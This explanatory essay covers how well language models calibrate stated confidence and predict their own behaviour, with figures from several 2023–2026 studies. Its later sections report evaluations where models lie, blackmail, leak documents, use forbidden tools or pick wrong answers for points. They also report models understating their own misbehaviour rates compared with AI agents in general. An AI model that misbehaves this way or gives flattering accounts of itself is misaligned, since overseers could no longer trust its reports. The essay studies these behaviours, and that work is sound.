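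The complaint about equal steps is stronger. Using 5-point bins puts 96% and 99.99999% in the same bin, just as it does 51% and 54.99999%, although the first two leave risks of one in 25 and one in ten million. The usual remedy is to use log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where equal steps multiply the odds by equal factors. Going from 0.1% to 1% is then about as large a step as going from 1% to 9%.

niplav's alternative test works as follows:

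1. Convert each forecast to log-odds.
2. Add a random number from a range of width w centred on zero.
3. Convert the result back to a probability and compute the logarithmic score.
4. Repeat this many times and average the scores.
5. Increase w until the average is worse than the original score by 0.01.

A smaller final width is supposed to mean that the forecasts were more precise. niplav obtained about 1.5 for survey forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, 1.3 for its prediction markets, 1.2 for the forecasting site Metaculus and 1.3 for another site, PredictionBook. A width of 1.2 would blur a forecast of 50% into a range of 35% to 65%, and a forecast of 3.7% into a range of about 2.1% to 6.5%. niplav admits that the method is slow, that it is unreliable for small sets of forecasts and that the cut-off of 0.01 is arbitrary.

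There is a worse problem, which shows up when the logarithmic penalty is written in terms of the log-odds L, with y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

penalty = ln(1 + e^L) − yL

The outcome appears only in the term yL. Noise with a mean of zero leaves this term unchanged on average, so the expected loss doesn't depend on what happened. Randomly shuffling the same forecasts among the questions would give the same result. Any set of forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 100% reaches the cut-off at a width of about 1.2, regardless of their accuracy.

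This version of the noise test therefore can't detect false precision. The log-odds scale is still worth keeping, because researchers can round or shuffle forecasts on it, and the outcomes will then affect the result.

### Checking a stated rate for an action

How many runs researchers need to check a stated rate depends on the difference they want to detect. If the true rate is p and they want the alternative to lie two standard errors away, at a distance d, the number is

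n = 4p(1 − p) / d²

If the true rate is 3.7%, ruling out 5% takes about 840 independent runs. Ruling out 4% takes about 16,000, because the standard error has to fall to 0.15 percentage points, and ruling out 3.8% takes about 143,000. Showing that a forecast of 4% has a worse Brier score than 3.7% takes about 63,000 runs, more than ruling out 4% directly. The 4% forecast scores worse only if the measured rate is below the midpoint of 3.85%, and 3.7% has to be two standard errors below that midpoint.

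A measurement can have false precision too. If a model gives in to pushback 37 times in 1,000 runs, the measured rate is 3.7% with a standard error of 0.6 points. Reporting the result as "37 out of 1,000", much as Lewis recommends, keeps the digits and lets readers see how little information the last one carries.

The runs also have to be independent samples of whatever the claim is about. Suppose the claim covers pushback in general, and the rate varies between wordings of the objection with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 16 wordings, the standard error will be at least 0.5 points, even if researchers run each wording a thousand times. Checking the decimal would take hundreds of wordings as well as thousands of runs. The spread is probably larger than 2 points, since Gupta and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt can matter a lot.

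The rounding test needs many situations with different stated probabilities. For each situation, researchers can square the difference between the stated probability and the measured rate, do the same for the rounded probability, and compare the two.

### Rare harmful acts

If a model's true rate of taking an action is p, the chance that it never takes the action in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of about 0.3%, this chance is 5% for 1,000 runs, so 1,000 runs without the action support only the claim that the rate is below about 0.3%. A model that states 0.01% may be right, but a model with a true rate of 0.2% would also complete 1,000 runs without taking the action about 14% of the time. Supporting the claim that the rate is below 0.01%, at the same 5% threshold, takes about 30,000 runs without the action.

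The differences between such small numbers matter because people use models so often. Over 1,000 independent occasions, the chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰:

| Probability on each occasion | Average number of events in 1,000 occasions | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 63% |
| 1% | 10 | nearly 100% |

The second significant digit of a stated per-run probability affects predictions much less than the order of magnitude does. Over 1,000 runs, going from 0.10% to 0.13% raises the chance of at least one event from 63% to 73%, and going from 1.0% to 1.3% leaves it at nearly 100%. The second digit also takes far more runs to check. If the true rate is 1%, about 500 runs are enough to rule out 0.1%, but distinguishing a true rate of 0.10% from 0.13% takes about 44,000.

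These chances apply only if the occasions are independent. If a rare kind of request always triggers the harmful act, a user who makes that request every day will trigger the act every day, while a user who never makes it is safe over all 1,000 occasions.

Rounding to whole percentages is a poor test for rare acts. It turns both 0.01% and 0.1% into 0%, which barely changes the Brier score. Even stating 1% for an act with a true rate of 0.1% adds only 0.00008 to the score, less than stating 50% for an event with a probability of 51%. Researchers can instead round to the nearest power of ten (0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%) and compare logarithmic scores before and after rounding. If a model's forecasts score no worse after this rounding, its "0.7%" is no more useful than "about 1%".

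## Stated confidence in answers: its calibration and its digits

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the percentage a chatbot gave when asked was often a better guide to whether its answer was right than the probabilities behind its output. The study tested five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on trivia, science exam questions and questions about common misconceptions. Many of the models didn't expose token probabilities, so the researchers asked each question ten times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer. The table shows the calibration error, where lower is better.

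| Model and questions | Share of ten replies | Stated probability | Stated probability after listing four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, science | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT, misconceptions | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

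For the last column, the model listed four possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable one. Considering alternatives also reduces overconfidence in people. Stated probabilities didn't always do better than sampled ones, since Claude 1's did worse on science questions (0.265 against 0.216).

The result partly reflects how poor the alternative was. Developers had tuned these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. Tian and colleagues note that this encourages a model to put most of its probability on the preferred answer, even if that answer is often wrong. They found that such tuning generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The stated probabilities were closer to the right level but ranked answers only slightly better, with ChatGPT's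 ranking score on trivia rising from 0.869 to 0.879.

### Calibration in 2025 and 2026

Newer models are still often overconfident in their answers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it rated 95 out of 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79% of those it rated 100. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), better prompts don't consistently remove this overconfidence, although combining stated confidence with repeated sampling can help.

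Pres and colleagues cite two studies for the claim that reinforcement learning can degrade calibration further. A plausible reason is that a model that earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gets the same reward whether it writes "60%" or "99%", so the training gives it no incentive to state an accurate percentage. Developers can add that incentive by using a proper scoring rule to include the percentage in the reward.

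Lin and colleagues took a similar approach with GPT-3, penalising the squared difference between the stated probability and the model's accuracy on groups of similar questions, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* explains. More recent methods target particular causes of overconfidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes one based on the idea that overconfidence arises partly because models rate an answer without taking it into account, and another that trains the answer and the confidence separately. The paper also points out that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes.

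### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Training can greatly improve a model's estimates of its accuracy, but what the model learns depends on how familiar the questions are. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the training set included none of the test topics.

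Before training, the models' written estimates were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the researchers read the trained models' estimates from a probe, a small added component that turns the network's internal activity into a number, instead of from written text. The trained models could no longer answer questions.

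Yax and colleagues compared the trained estimates with accuracy and with output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours one option, whether right or wrong. For a question with M options and probabilities p₁ to p_M, it is

consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Consistency is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it gives all the probability to one option. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the right one, its accuracy on that question is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88.

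On medical topics outside the training set, estimates from one Qwen model had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were far too high on many questions where the model kept choosing the same wrong option. On new arithmetic problems, which closely resembled the training problems, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Across all the models, estimates followed accuracy more closely on questions similar to the training data and consistency more closely on unfamiliar ones.

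This makes sense, because a model can learn its track record on a familiar type of question much as an outside observer could. On an unfamiliar question, it can rely only on how strongly it prefers an answer, and a false belief can be as strong as a true one. Training on an answer key therefore won't necessarily teach a model to recognise its confident mistakes on other types of question.

### Clustering on round numbers

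Dai and Wang tested whether models use the full range of a confidence scale. They gave six models 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions about misconceptions from TruthfulQA. Each model answered at temperature zero and then rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty).

| Model | Commonest rating | Share of answers given it | Accuracy of those answers | Share given the three commonest ratings | Different ratings used |
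|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

The scale has 101 possible ratings, but the models used only 15 to 28 of them. Between 89% and 97% of ratings were multiples of five. Every model's most common rating overstated its accuracy, most of all for Qwen3-30B, which was wrong on 29% of the answers it rated as certain.

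Unusual ranges reduced the clustering but didn't remove it. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five make up about a fifth of the possible ratings, but the models used them for 71% to 83% of their answers. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was still 58% to 68%, and 9% to 21% of the models' ratings fell clearly outside the scale.

Even with the bottom of the scale raised to 60, models still clustered their ratings near the top. For Qwen3-30B, the middle 90% of ratings covered just 3.1% of the new range. A model that treated 60 as "no confidence" should have moved its ratings to match the new scale.

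Dai and Wang also looked at the probabilities the sampler uses to pick a rating. For Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B on MMLU, multiples of five received 92.4% and 94.1% of the probability they measured among the top tokens. On a scale from 0 to 20, these shares fell to 67.3% and 69.8%. So the preference for round numbers is in the network's own probabilities and doesn't come only from always choosing the most likely token. In a separate test at temperature one, GPT-5.2 still gave multiples of five 88.1% of the time.

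Dai and Wang suspect that models prefer these numbers because they are common in training text. This is plausible, but the token probabilities can't confirm it, because clustering in the written ratings would also appear in those probabilities whatever its cause.

### Fewer steps on the scale

A coarser scale might lose information, or it might only remove digits that models barely use. Dai and Wang compared scales ranging from 0–5 to 0–100 using metacognitive efficiency, which is meant to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, adjusted for task difficulty.

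The calculation starts with a cut-off for high confidence. If H is the share of right answers above the cut-off and F the share of wrong answers above it, the separation is

z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into its position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong answers are above the cut-off, the separation is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the two shares are equal and the separation is zero. This quantity is called meta-d′. Dividing it by d′, a measure of performance on the task itself, gives the efficiency. A value of 1 is supposed to mean that the ratings capture all the information available.

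| Scale | Average efficiency across seven models |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 |

The averages include a seventh model, Llama-3-8B. Every model did better with the 0–20 scale than with the 0–100 scale. GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. For these two models, the 0–20 scale was still better on MMLU at higher temperatures, and for GPT-5.2 it was still better when the researchers changed the prompt.

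A 0–20 scale has 21 levels, 5 points apart on a 0–100 scale, so a rating of 19 corresponds to 95. Models mostly use these same levels on the 0–100 scale. The coarser scale removes the values between them and replaces familiar numbers such as 95 with less familiar ones. If the values in between had carried much information, the 0–100 scale should have done better.

There are reasons to doubt that 0–20 is the best scale. In Dai and Wang's formulas, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the confidence ratings and differ only in the cut-off, although d′ should measure performance on the task itself. Their cut-offs for high confidence, 90% and 95% of the way up the scale, also suit some scales better than others. On the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, only the top rating is above either cut-off.

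Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. On MMLU, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for 66.1% of its answers and got 83% of those right, compared with 82% of all its answers. Because these accuracies are so close, its AUROC could be no higher than about 0.6, however well it ranked the remaining answers. The same calculation gives a maximum of less than 0.66 for the other two datasets, but the study reports an average AUROC of 0.79. The clustering doesn't depend on the AUROC figures, and other researchers have found it too.

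The gain in calibration is also smaller than it looks. On MMLU, switching GPT-5.2 to the 0–20 scale reduced its ECE from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that each held the same number of answers. Llama 4 Maverick's ECE fell from 0.115 to 0.082 with the first method and from 0.078 to 0.075 with the second. When most ratings take two or three values, the position of a bin's edge can affect the ECE more than the scale does.

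A study of translation also favoured coarse ratings. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) had two open models from 2024, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, rate individual words in their own translations from English into five languages. The models gave either a number from 0 to 1 or one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain", which the researchers converted to numbers in steps of 0.2. The researchers did not tell the models that the translations were their own.

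The average ECE was lower with labels than with numbers, at 0.12 versus 0.26 for Aya23 and 0.09 versus 0.24 for Llama3-70B. But labels didn't consistently help the models find errors. On a score that combines how many errors a model finds with how many of the words it flags are actually wrong, Llama3-70B rose slightly from 0.16 to 0.17, while Aya23 fell from 0.13 to 0.10. Most words were correct, and the models tended to underrate them, so labels that convert to higher numbers could improve calibration without identifying errors any better. Tian and colleagues had found in 2023 that numbers worked at least as well as verbal labels, so the advantage of labels may depend on the task.

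### Good rankings and poor thresholds

A company might let a model handle the cases it is most confident about and send the rest to a person. This requires a confidence threshold, and a coarse score can rank cases well but still leave very few thresholds to choose from.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. It gives 81 answers a confidence of 95, of which 80 are right, and 19 answers a confidence of 85, of which 10 are right. The AUROC is 0.89, which is good. But a company using these ratings to decide which answers to accept can accept either the 81 answers rated 95, with an error rate of 1.2%, or all 100, with an error rate of 10%. Even if it could tolerate 5% errors, it would have to stop at 81, because the ratings don't distinguish the other 19 answers from one another.

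Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, measured this problem in yes-or-no tasks. They tested nine models on three sets of questions, covering general reading, biomedical research and whether one sentence follows from another. They excluded two pairs of model and dataset with too many unreadable replies, leaving 25. In a typical pair, the model used only six different confidence levels (the range was 1 to 13), and 58% of the cases shared the most common one.

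Sun and colleagues conclude that the scores ranked cases surprisingly well. But they measured how well the scores separate cases where the right answer is "yes" from cases where it is "no", after converting a "no" with 95% confidence into a 5% probability of "yes". Their measure therefore depends on the model's answers as well as its confidence, and an accurate model will do well on it even if its confidence is a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

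The measure is also too high for scores with many ties. GPT-5-nano gave a constant score on all three datasets, so its scores couldn't rank anything, but its results were between 0.81 and 0.83. Random guessing should get about 0.62 to 0.66, the share of "yes" cases. GPT-5-nano's results are exactly halfway between that share and 1, which is what happens when a straight line joins the only available threshold to a perfect score.

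Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, show how much such lines can matter. They compared five ways of obtaining confidence from Qwen3-32B, an open model, using the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). The curve tracks how accuracy changes as a system rejects more of its least confident answers. One method asked the model to classify each case four times and used the agreement between the replies. It ranked first, with an AUARC of 0.808, when straight lines joined the thresholds, but last, with 0.683, when the curve stayed flat between them. The flat version is fairer, because no threshold corresponds to the points along the sloping lines.

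When a model states only a few distinct confidence values, there are few thresholds to choose from, and a small gain in accuracy can require rejecting many more cases. In a test on the sentiment of film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values and stated 95% in more than half of the cases. Rejecting 23.6% of the cases gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. A company that needed 98% would have had to move to the next threshold and reject 39.7%.

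### Recovering finer numbers

Asking for more digits, the obvious remedy, made things worse. When Sun and colleagues asked for confidence to three decimals, the ranking score fell in all six combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-70B on sentence pairs, it dropped from 0.968 to 0.822. For GPT-4o-mini on biomedical questions, it dropped from 0.936 to 0.580, slightly below what random guessing would score. Ties inflate this score and finer numbers produce fewer of them, but that can't explain a result below chance.

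A better method uses the probabilities of the digits that the model didn't write. When a model writes "95", it may have come close to writing "85" or "90". Merdjanovska and colleagues take the average over all possible digits in each position:

confidence = Σ_d 10d × P(first digit is d) + Σ_d d × P(second digit is d)

Suppose the first digit has an 80% probability of being 9 and a 20% probability of being 8. The second has a 70% probability of being 5, a 20% probability of being 0 and a 10% probability of being 8. The average first digit is 8.8, which contributes 88 points, and the average second digit adds 4.3, so the confidence is 92.3%, although the model wrote 95%. This is an approximation because the method treats the digits as independent, when the second depends on the first. The method also needs adjusting for models that write a two-digit number as a single token.

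A user without access to token probabilities can ask for the rating several times and average them. The table compares these methods for Qwen3-32B across four classification tasks. The AUARC column uses the flat version of the curve, and cost is relative to that of asking for a classification alone.

| Method | Share of ratings at the five commonest values | ECE | AUROC | AUARC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
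| One written rating | 92% | 0.235 | 0.661 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Average of four written ratings | 45% | 0.238 | 0.678 | 0.734 | 6.8 |
| Average over digit probabilities | 1% | 0.234 | 0.670 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| Agreement among four classifications | 100% | 0.296 | 0.573 | 0.683 | 4.0 |

Averaging over digit probabilities increased the number of different confidence values per task from 8–12 to 630–2,227. In the film-review test, it achieved at least 98% accuracy while rejecting 28.1% of cases instead of 39.7%.

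The extra digits did little else. The ECE was almost unchanged, so a rating of 92.3% was no closer to the model's actual accuracy than the original 95%. AUROC rose by only 0.009. AUROC is more informative here than AUARC, because ties lower AUARC and even random digits would raise it by breaking them, whereas random digits would leave AUROC unchanged on average. The written rating works roughly like a rounded version of the digit average, so the small AUROC gain suggests that most of the ranking information survives rounding.

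Sun and colleagues obtained finer confidence scores by asking each model ten different questions about a case. These were either paraphrases of the original or smaller questions about particular features, such as how many words two sentences share. They trained a simple statistical model on labelled examples to combine the ten replies. With the smaller questions, the typical number of confidence levels rose from 6 to 228, and the share of cases at the most common level fell from 58% to 3%.

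Ranking improved in only 4 of the 25 combinations with the smaller questions and in 9 with the paraphrases. The gains came mainly from weak models. Llama-3.1-8B's score on sentence pairs, for instance, rose from 0.799 to 0.952 with the paraphrases. For models already more than 90% accurate, the average ranking score fell by 0.048. The ten replies always took more computation and usually gave finer control, but they didn't reliably improve the ranking.

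Sun and colleagues gave the original ratings extra digits by adding small random amounts, but in 17 of 18 combinations this didn't let a system handle more cases at a given error rate. So the practical benefits of finer scores depended on real information from the extra questions.

Sun and colleagues also tested two models that exposed the token probabilities for "yes" and "no", most of which were above 99%. They applied temperature scaling, which spreads out such extreme values without changing their order, so the numbers look finer but contain no new information. With 200 evenly spaced thresholds, the share of cases that GPT-4o-mini could handle at a 5% error rate rose from between 0% and 5% to between 63% and 75%. Setting a threshold at an exact decimal, such as 99.87%, could have given the same benefit without the correction.

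### Models' estimates of their own abilities

Models are often overconfident about individual answers, but they can also underestimate what they know. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Some researchers who test a model's financial forecasts ask it whether it already knows the outcomes. On the facts Nie used to compare claimed and actual knowledge, GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but claimed to know only 38%. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know, compared with about 27% expected by chance.

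If these percentages all cover the same facts, GPT-5 must have been right about nearly everything it claimed to know. Its claims would then separate safer answers from less safe ones fairly well, although they greatly understated its knowledge. Some models instead overstated their knowledge, claiming to know facts from up to seven quarters after their measured knowledge ended.

Recent models also underestimate their general ability. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026) reports quick experiments in which models estimated their own score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates. The models couldn't identify their version unless the prompt included it, though they could identify their family as Claude or ChatGPT.

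Web access and the chance to test themselves by writing code barely changed the models' estimates. When models did revise them, it was mostly because they had worked out where their training data ended and assumed they were released after that. Variengien suggests that models may judge themselves more by what their training text says older AI systems could do than by their own performance. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' predictions of their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general.

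These results are compatible with the overconfidence found in question answering. After answering a question, a model can draw on how strongly it favoured that answer. When it estimates its general ability, it has no particular answer to evaluate, and descriptions of weaker, older systems may then lower its estimate.

### From answers to actions

These findings all concern answers and abilities, and some are more likely than others to apply to actions. Clustering on round numbers probably will, because a model writes "5%" for the chance of giving in to a user the same way it writes "95%" for the chance of being right. But most of the evidence comes from the top of the scale, and a safety researcher asking about harmful acts would mainly see numbers near zero, where models might cluster on 0, 1 and 5. The experiment with three decimals tested only classification, but it also gives some reason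 to distrust a figure such as 3.7%.

A model can be overconfident about trivia and still overestimate how often it will break a rule, so the direction of its error on answers doesn't reveal the direction of its error on predictions of its own behaviour. A correction that developers fitted to answers can't be expected to fix those predictions either, since even a change of topic altered what the models were tracking in the study by Yax and colleagues.

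The finding about consistency is more encouraging for actions than for answers, because a model will often take an action it strongly favours, while an answer it strongly favours can still be wrong. The trained estimates tracked how strongly a model favoured an option, even on unfamiliar topics. But consistency doesn't show which option the model favours, since it is 0.86 whether the model gives in on 2% of runs or on 98%. The probe also had the full question, whereas a model asked about future pushback usually has only a general description of the situation.

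Averaging over digit probabilities might also improve models' predictions of their own actions. When Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject in the pushback test, it may still have given "5" or "10" a higher probability for some subjects than for others. If it gave "0" a probability of 80%, "5" a probability of 15% and "10" a probability of 5%, for example, the average would be 1.25%. Such averages could rank the subjects even though the written numbers were all the same. Researchers would have to compare the averages with measured rates to check the ranking, and the results for classification suggest that the averages would still be too high or too low.

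Unlike confidence in a finished answer, a prediction of an action can also go wrong because the situation changes before the act. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared what 11 models reported about themselves with what they did in four behavioural tasks. When the report and the task were in the same conversation, the models' stated intentions matched their behaviour about as well as people's do. In separate conversations, this held only for behaviour that depended little on the immediate prompt, and giving in to pushback depends on it heavily.

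## Self-predicted behaviour compared with measured behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar ran nine behavioural evaluations on twelve models, including the pushback test in which Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject. They counted Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro twice each, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. The other six were smaller models.

Two other evaluations used the same exam questions. One measured accuracy, and the other measured how often a model picked an option it believed was wrong because the exam awarded more points for it. A discrimination test measured how much decisions about loans, jobs or parole depended on an applicant's age, sex or race. Some of the remaining evaluations put the model under pressure to lie, use a forbidden tool or break an airline's booking rules. The airline evaluation also separately counted how often the model passed the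 customer to a human. The others gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die.

### One subject in the pushback test

Blandfort and Pawar based the measured rate for each exam subject on 20 questions, counting only those the model first answered correctly. To get the model's prediction, they gave it a description of the situation, including the subject. They also asked it the generic-agent question, which is the same but about capable AI agents in general. They correlated the predictions with the measured rates across subjects.

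For the subject that Blandfort and Pawar use as an illustration, Llama answered 0% to both questions. Llama always predicted 0% for itself, and a constant can't correlate with anything, so the researchers scored the correlation as zero. They then showed Llama the exact questions and pushback, asked for a prediction on each question and averaged the predictions by subject, which gave a correlation of 0.20. Averaging the other models' measured rates, without asking Llama anything, gave 0.37. The final test had only 23 subjects, so the gap between 0.20 and 0.37 could easily be chance, and the averages over many models and evaluations matter more.

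| Source of the prediction | Correlation with measured rates | Average absolute error | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 25 points | −19 points |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 27 points | −7 points |
| Model asked about itself, with the exact items | 0.24 | 23 points | −9 points |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, with the exact items | 0.28 | 24 points | −2 points |
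| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact items | 0.35 | 22 points | −8 points |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 18 points | −1 point |

A negative signed error means the predictions were too low. Another of the study's 15 methods was to ask a model which of two situations would be more likely to lead it to act. This comparison, made from descriptions alone, had a correlation of 0.22, so models that were almost useless at stating a rate could still rank some situations correctly.

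### The noise ceiling

Even perfect predictions of a model's true rates would not reach a correlation of 1 with the measured rates, because the measured rates contain sampling error. If a model's true rate of giving in is 30%, a measurement based on 20 answers has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A low correlation could therefore mean that the model predicts its behaviour poorly or that the researchers measured the behaviour too imprecisely.

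To separate these explanations, Blandfort and Pawar simulated measuring each set of rates twice and calculated how strongly the two measurements would correlate. This correlation is the reliability, and its square root is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect. With a reliability of 0.64, for example, the ceiling is 0.8, and a correlation of 0.24 is 30% of the ceiling. They dropped combinations of model and evaluation with a reliability below 0.5.

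Models that saw the exact items typically reached 27% of the ceiling when predicting their own behaviour. The average of other models' behaviour was a better predictor, typically reaching 69%, so measurement noise doesn't explain the weak self-predictions.

The filter also removed nine combinations in which the model never misbehaved. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, for example, never took the harmful action in the blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios, so a prediction of 0% would have been correct. If the models had predicted exactly 0% in all nine, including these combinations would have reduced the average understatement from 19 points to about 17.

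### Why the generic-agent question matters

If AI assistants generally give in more often on law questions than on algebra questions, a model could learn this from its training text and rank the subjects well without knowing anything about itself. The generic-agent question tests for this, because knowledge specific to the model should help it more on questions about itself than on questions about a generic agent.

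When the exact items were shown, predictions about AI agents in general did slightly better than predictions about the model itself. The 95% confidence interval for the advantage of asking about the model itself ran from −0.10 to +0.03, which includes zero.

The advantage of other models' answers, 0.35 against 0.24, may come partly from averaging, which usually cancels some forecasting errors and can therefore outperform a single forecaster who knows more. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison by scoring each model's predictions about itself against its own behaviour and against that of each other model. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25, so the predictions described other models almost equally well. Models also showed no advantage in using their own past results, from which Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, made better predictions than they did (0.28 against 0.19).

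How much there is for a model to know about itself depends on the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that other models' behaviour doesn't explain as

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the others, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is 0.44. It was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, since models mostly find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. A failure to beat the generic-agent question on exam accuracy therefore means little. On the airline task there was far more to know, but the model saw only the opening of a long interaction, and the failure may partly reflect how hard such interactions are to forecast.

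Answers to the generic-agent question may still contain some information about the model itself, because a model that reads a question to predict another model's answer may start working out its own. In a preliminary test on exam accuracy, models' predictions about a named other model matched their own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Self-predictions made from the exact items also added a little to what the other models' behaviour already explained (partial correlation 0.12).

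The study shows that asking models about "you" failed to bring out any more information about their own tendencies, but it doesn't prove that they contain none. Blandfort and Pawar had fixed their main claims before scoring the final test, which was wise because two clear advantages in the development data did not recur. In that data, models' predictions fitted their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour on two evaluations, by 0.21 and 0.17. In the final test, these differences were −0.11 and 0.03.

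Larger models were not clearly better at direct self-report on the four evaluations where the researchers could compare them. The difference was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, which includes a modest improvement. Across all twelve models, self-report tended to improve with ability, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### The favourable shift

Asking a model about itself changed the level of its answers. The table gives the average signed error, in percentage points, of predictions made from descriptions of the six evaluations in which a high rate means bad behaviour.

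| Behaviour | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to pushback | −8 | +5 |
| Choosing a wrong answer for more points | −2 | +31 |
| Breaking the airline's rules | −12 | −5 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die | −33 | −17 |

On average, models put their own rates of bad behaviour 15 points below those of AI agents in general, and their own exam accuracy 7 points above. Llama's 0% in the pushback test is an extreme case of models' common tendency to rate themselves favourably.

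Asking about a generic agent removed much of this bias but did not reduce the average absolute error, which was 27 percentage points, compared with 25 when the question was about the model itself. Overestimates had replaced some of the underestimates. For choosing wrong answers to earn points, the self-prediction was almost right on average, while the generic prediction was 31 percentage points too high. A developer who adjusted a model's answers by a fixed amount to correct for flattering self-predictions would still get many individual rates badly wrong.

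In an experiment with the six smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar found some support for the idea that a 0% describes how an assistant ought to behave. When they changed only the subject of the final question, from "you" to a typical AI assistant, the share of answers that were exactly zero fell from 72% to 49%. They interpret this as models treating "would you" as a question about policy and the generic-agent question as one about frequency. The models' reasoning fits this interpretation, since a model asked about itself would reply that it would not do such a thing, but when asked about a typical assistant on the same item, it would discuss how strongly such systems respond to a confident user.

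Models denied the bad behaviour more strongly when researchers described it more explicitly. One Gemini model estimated its average rate of choosing wrong answers for points at 75% when the description was vague, and at 0% when the researchers explained exactly what they were counting. The extra detail should have helped the model predict its behaviour, but it also made the socially acceptable answer clearer.

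If models knew their true rates but hid them, an indirect question might reveal those rates. Blandfort and Pawar used a method from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which the model stated only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in. They then compared its totals for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour. The resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour. This is some evidence against simple concealment, though a model might also give a misleading total.

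### Models that predict their own next reply

Other experiments have found better self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own replies, such as the second character, whether a number would be even, or whether they would choose the option that made more money. They then trained a different model on the same facts about the first one's behaviour and tested both on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

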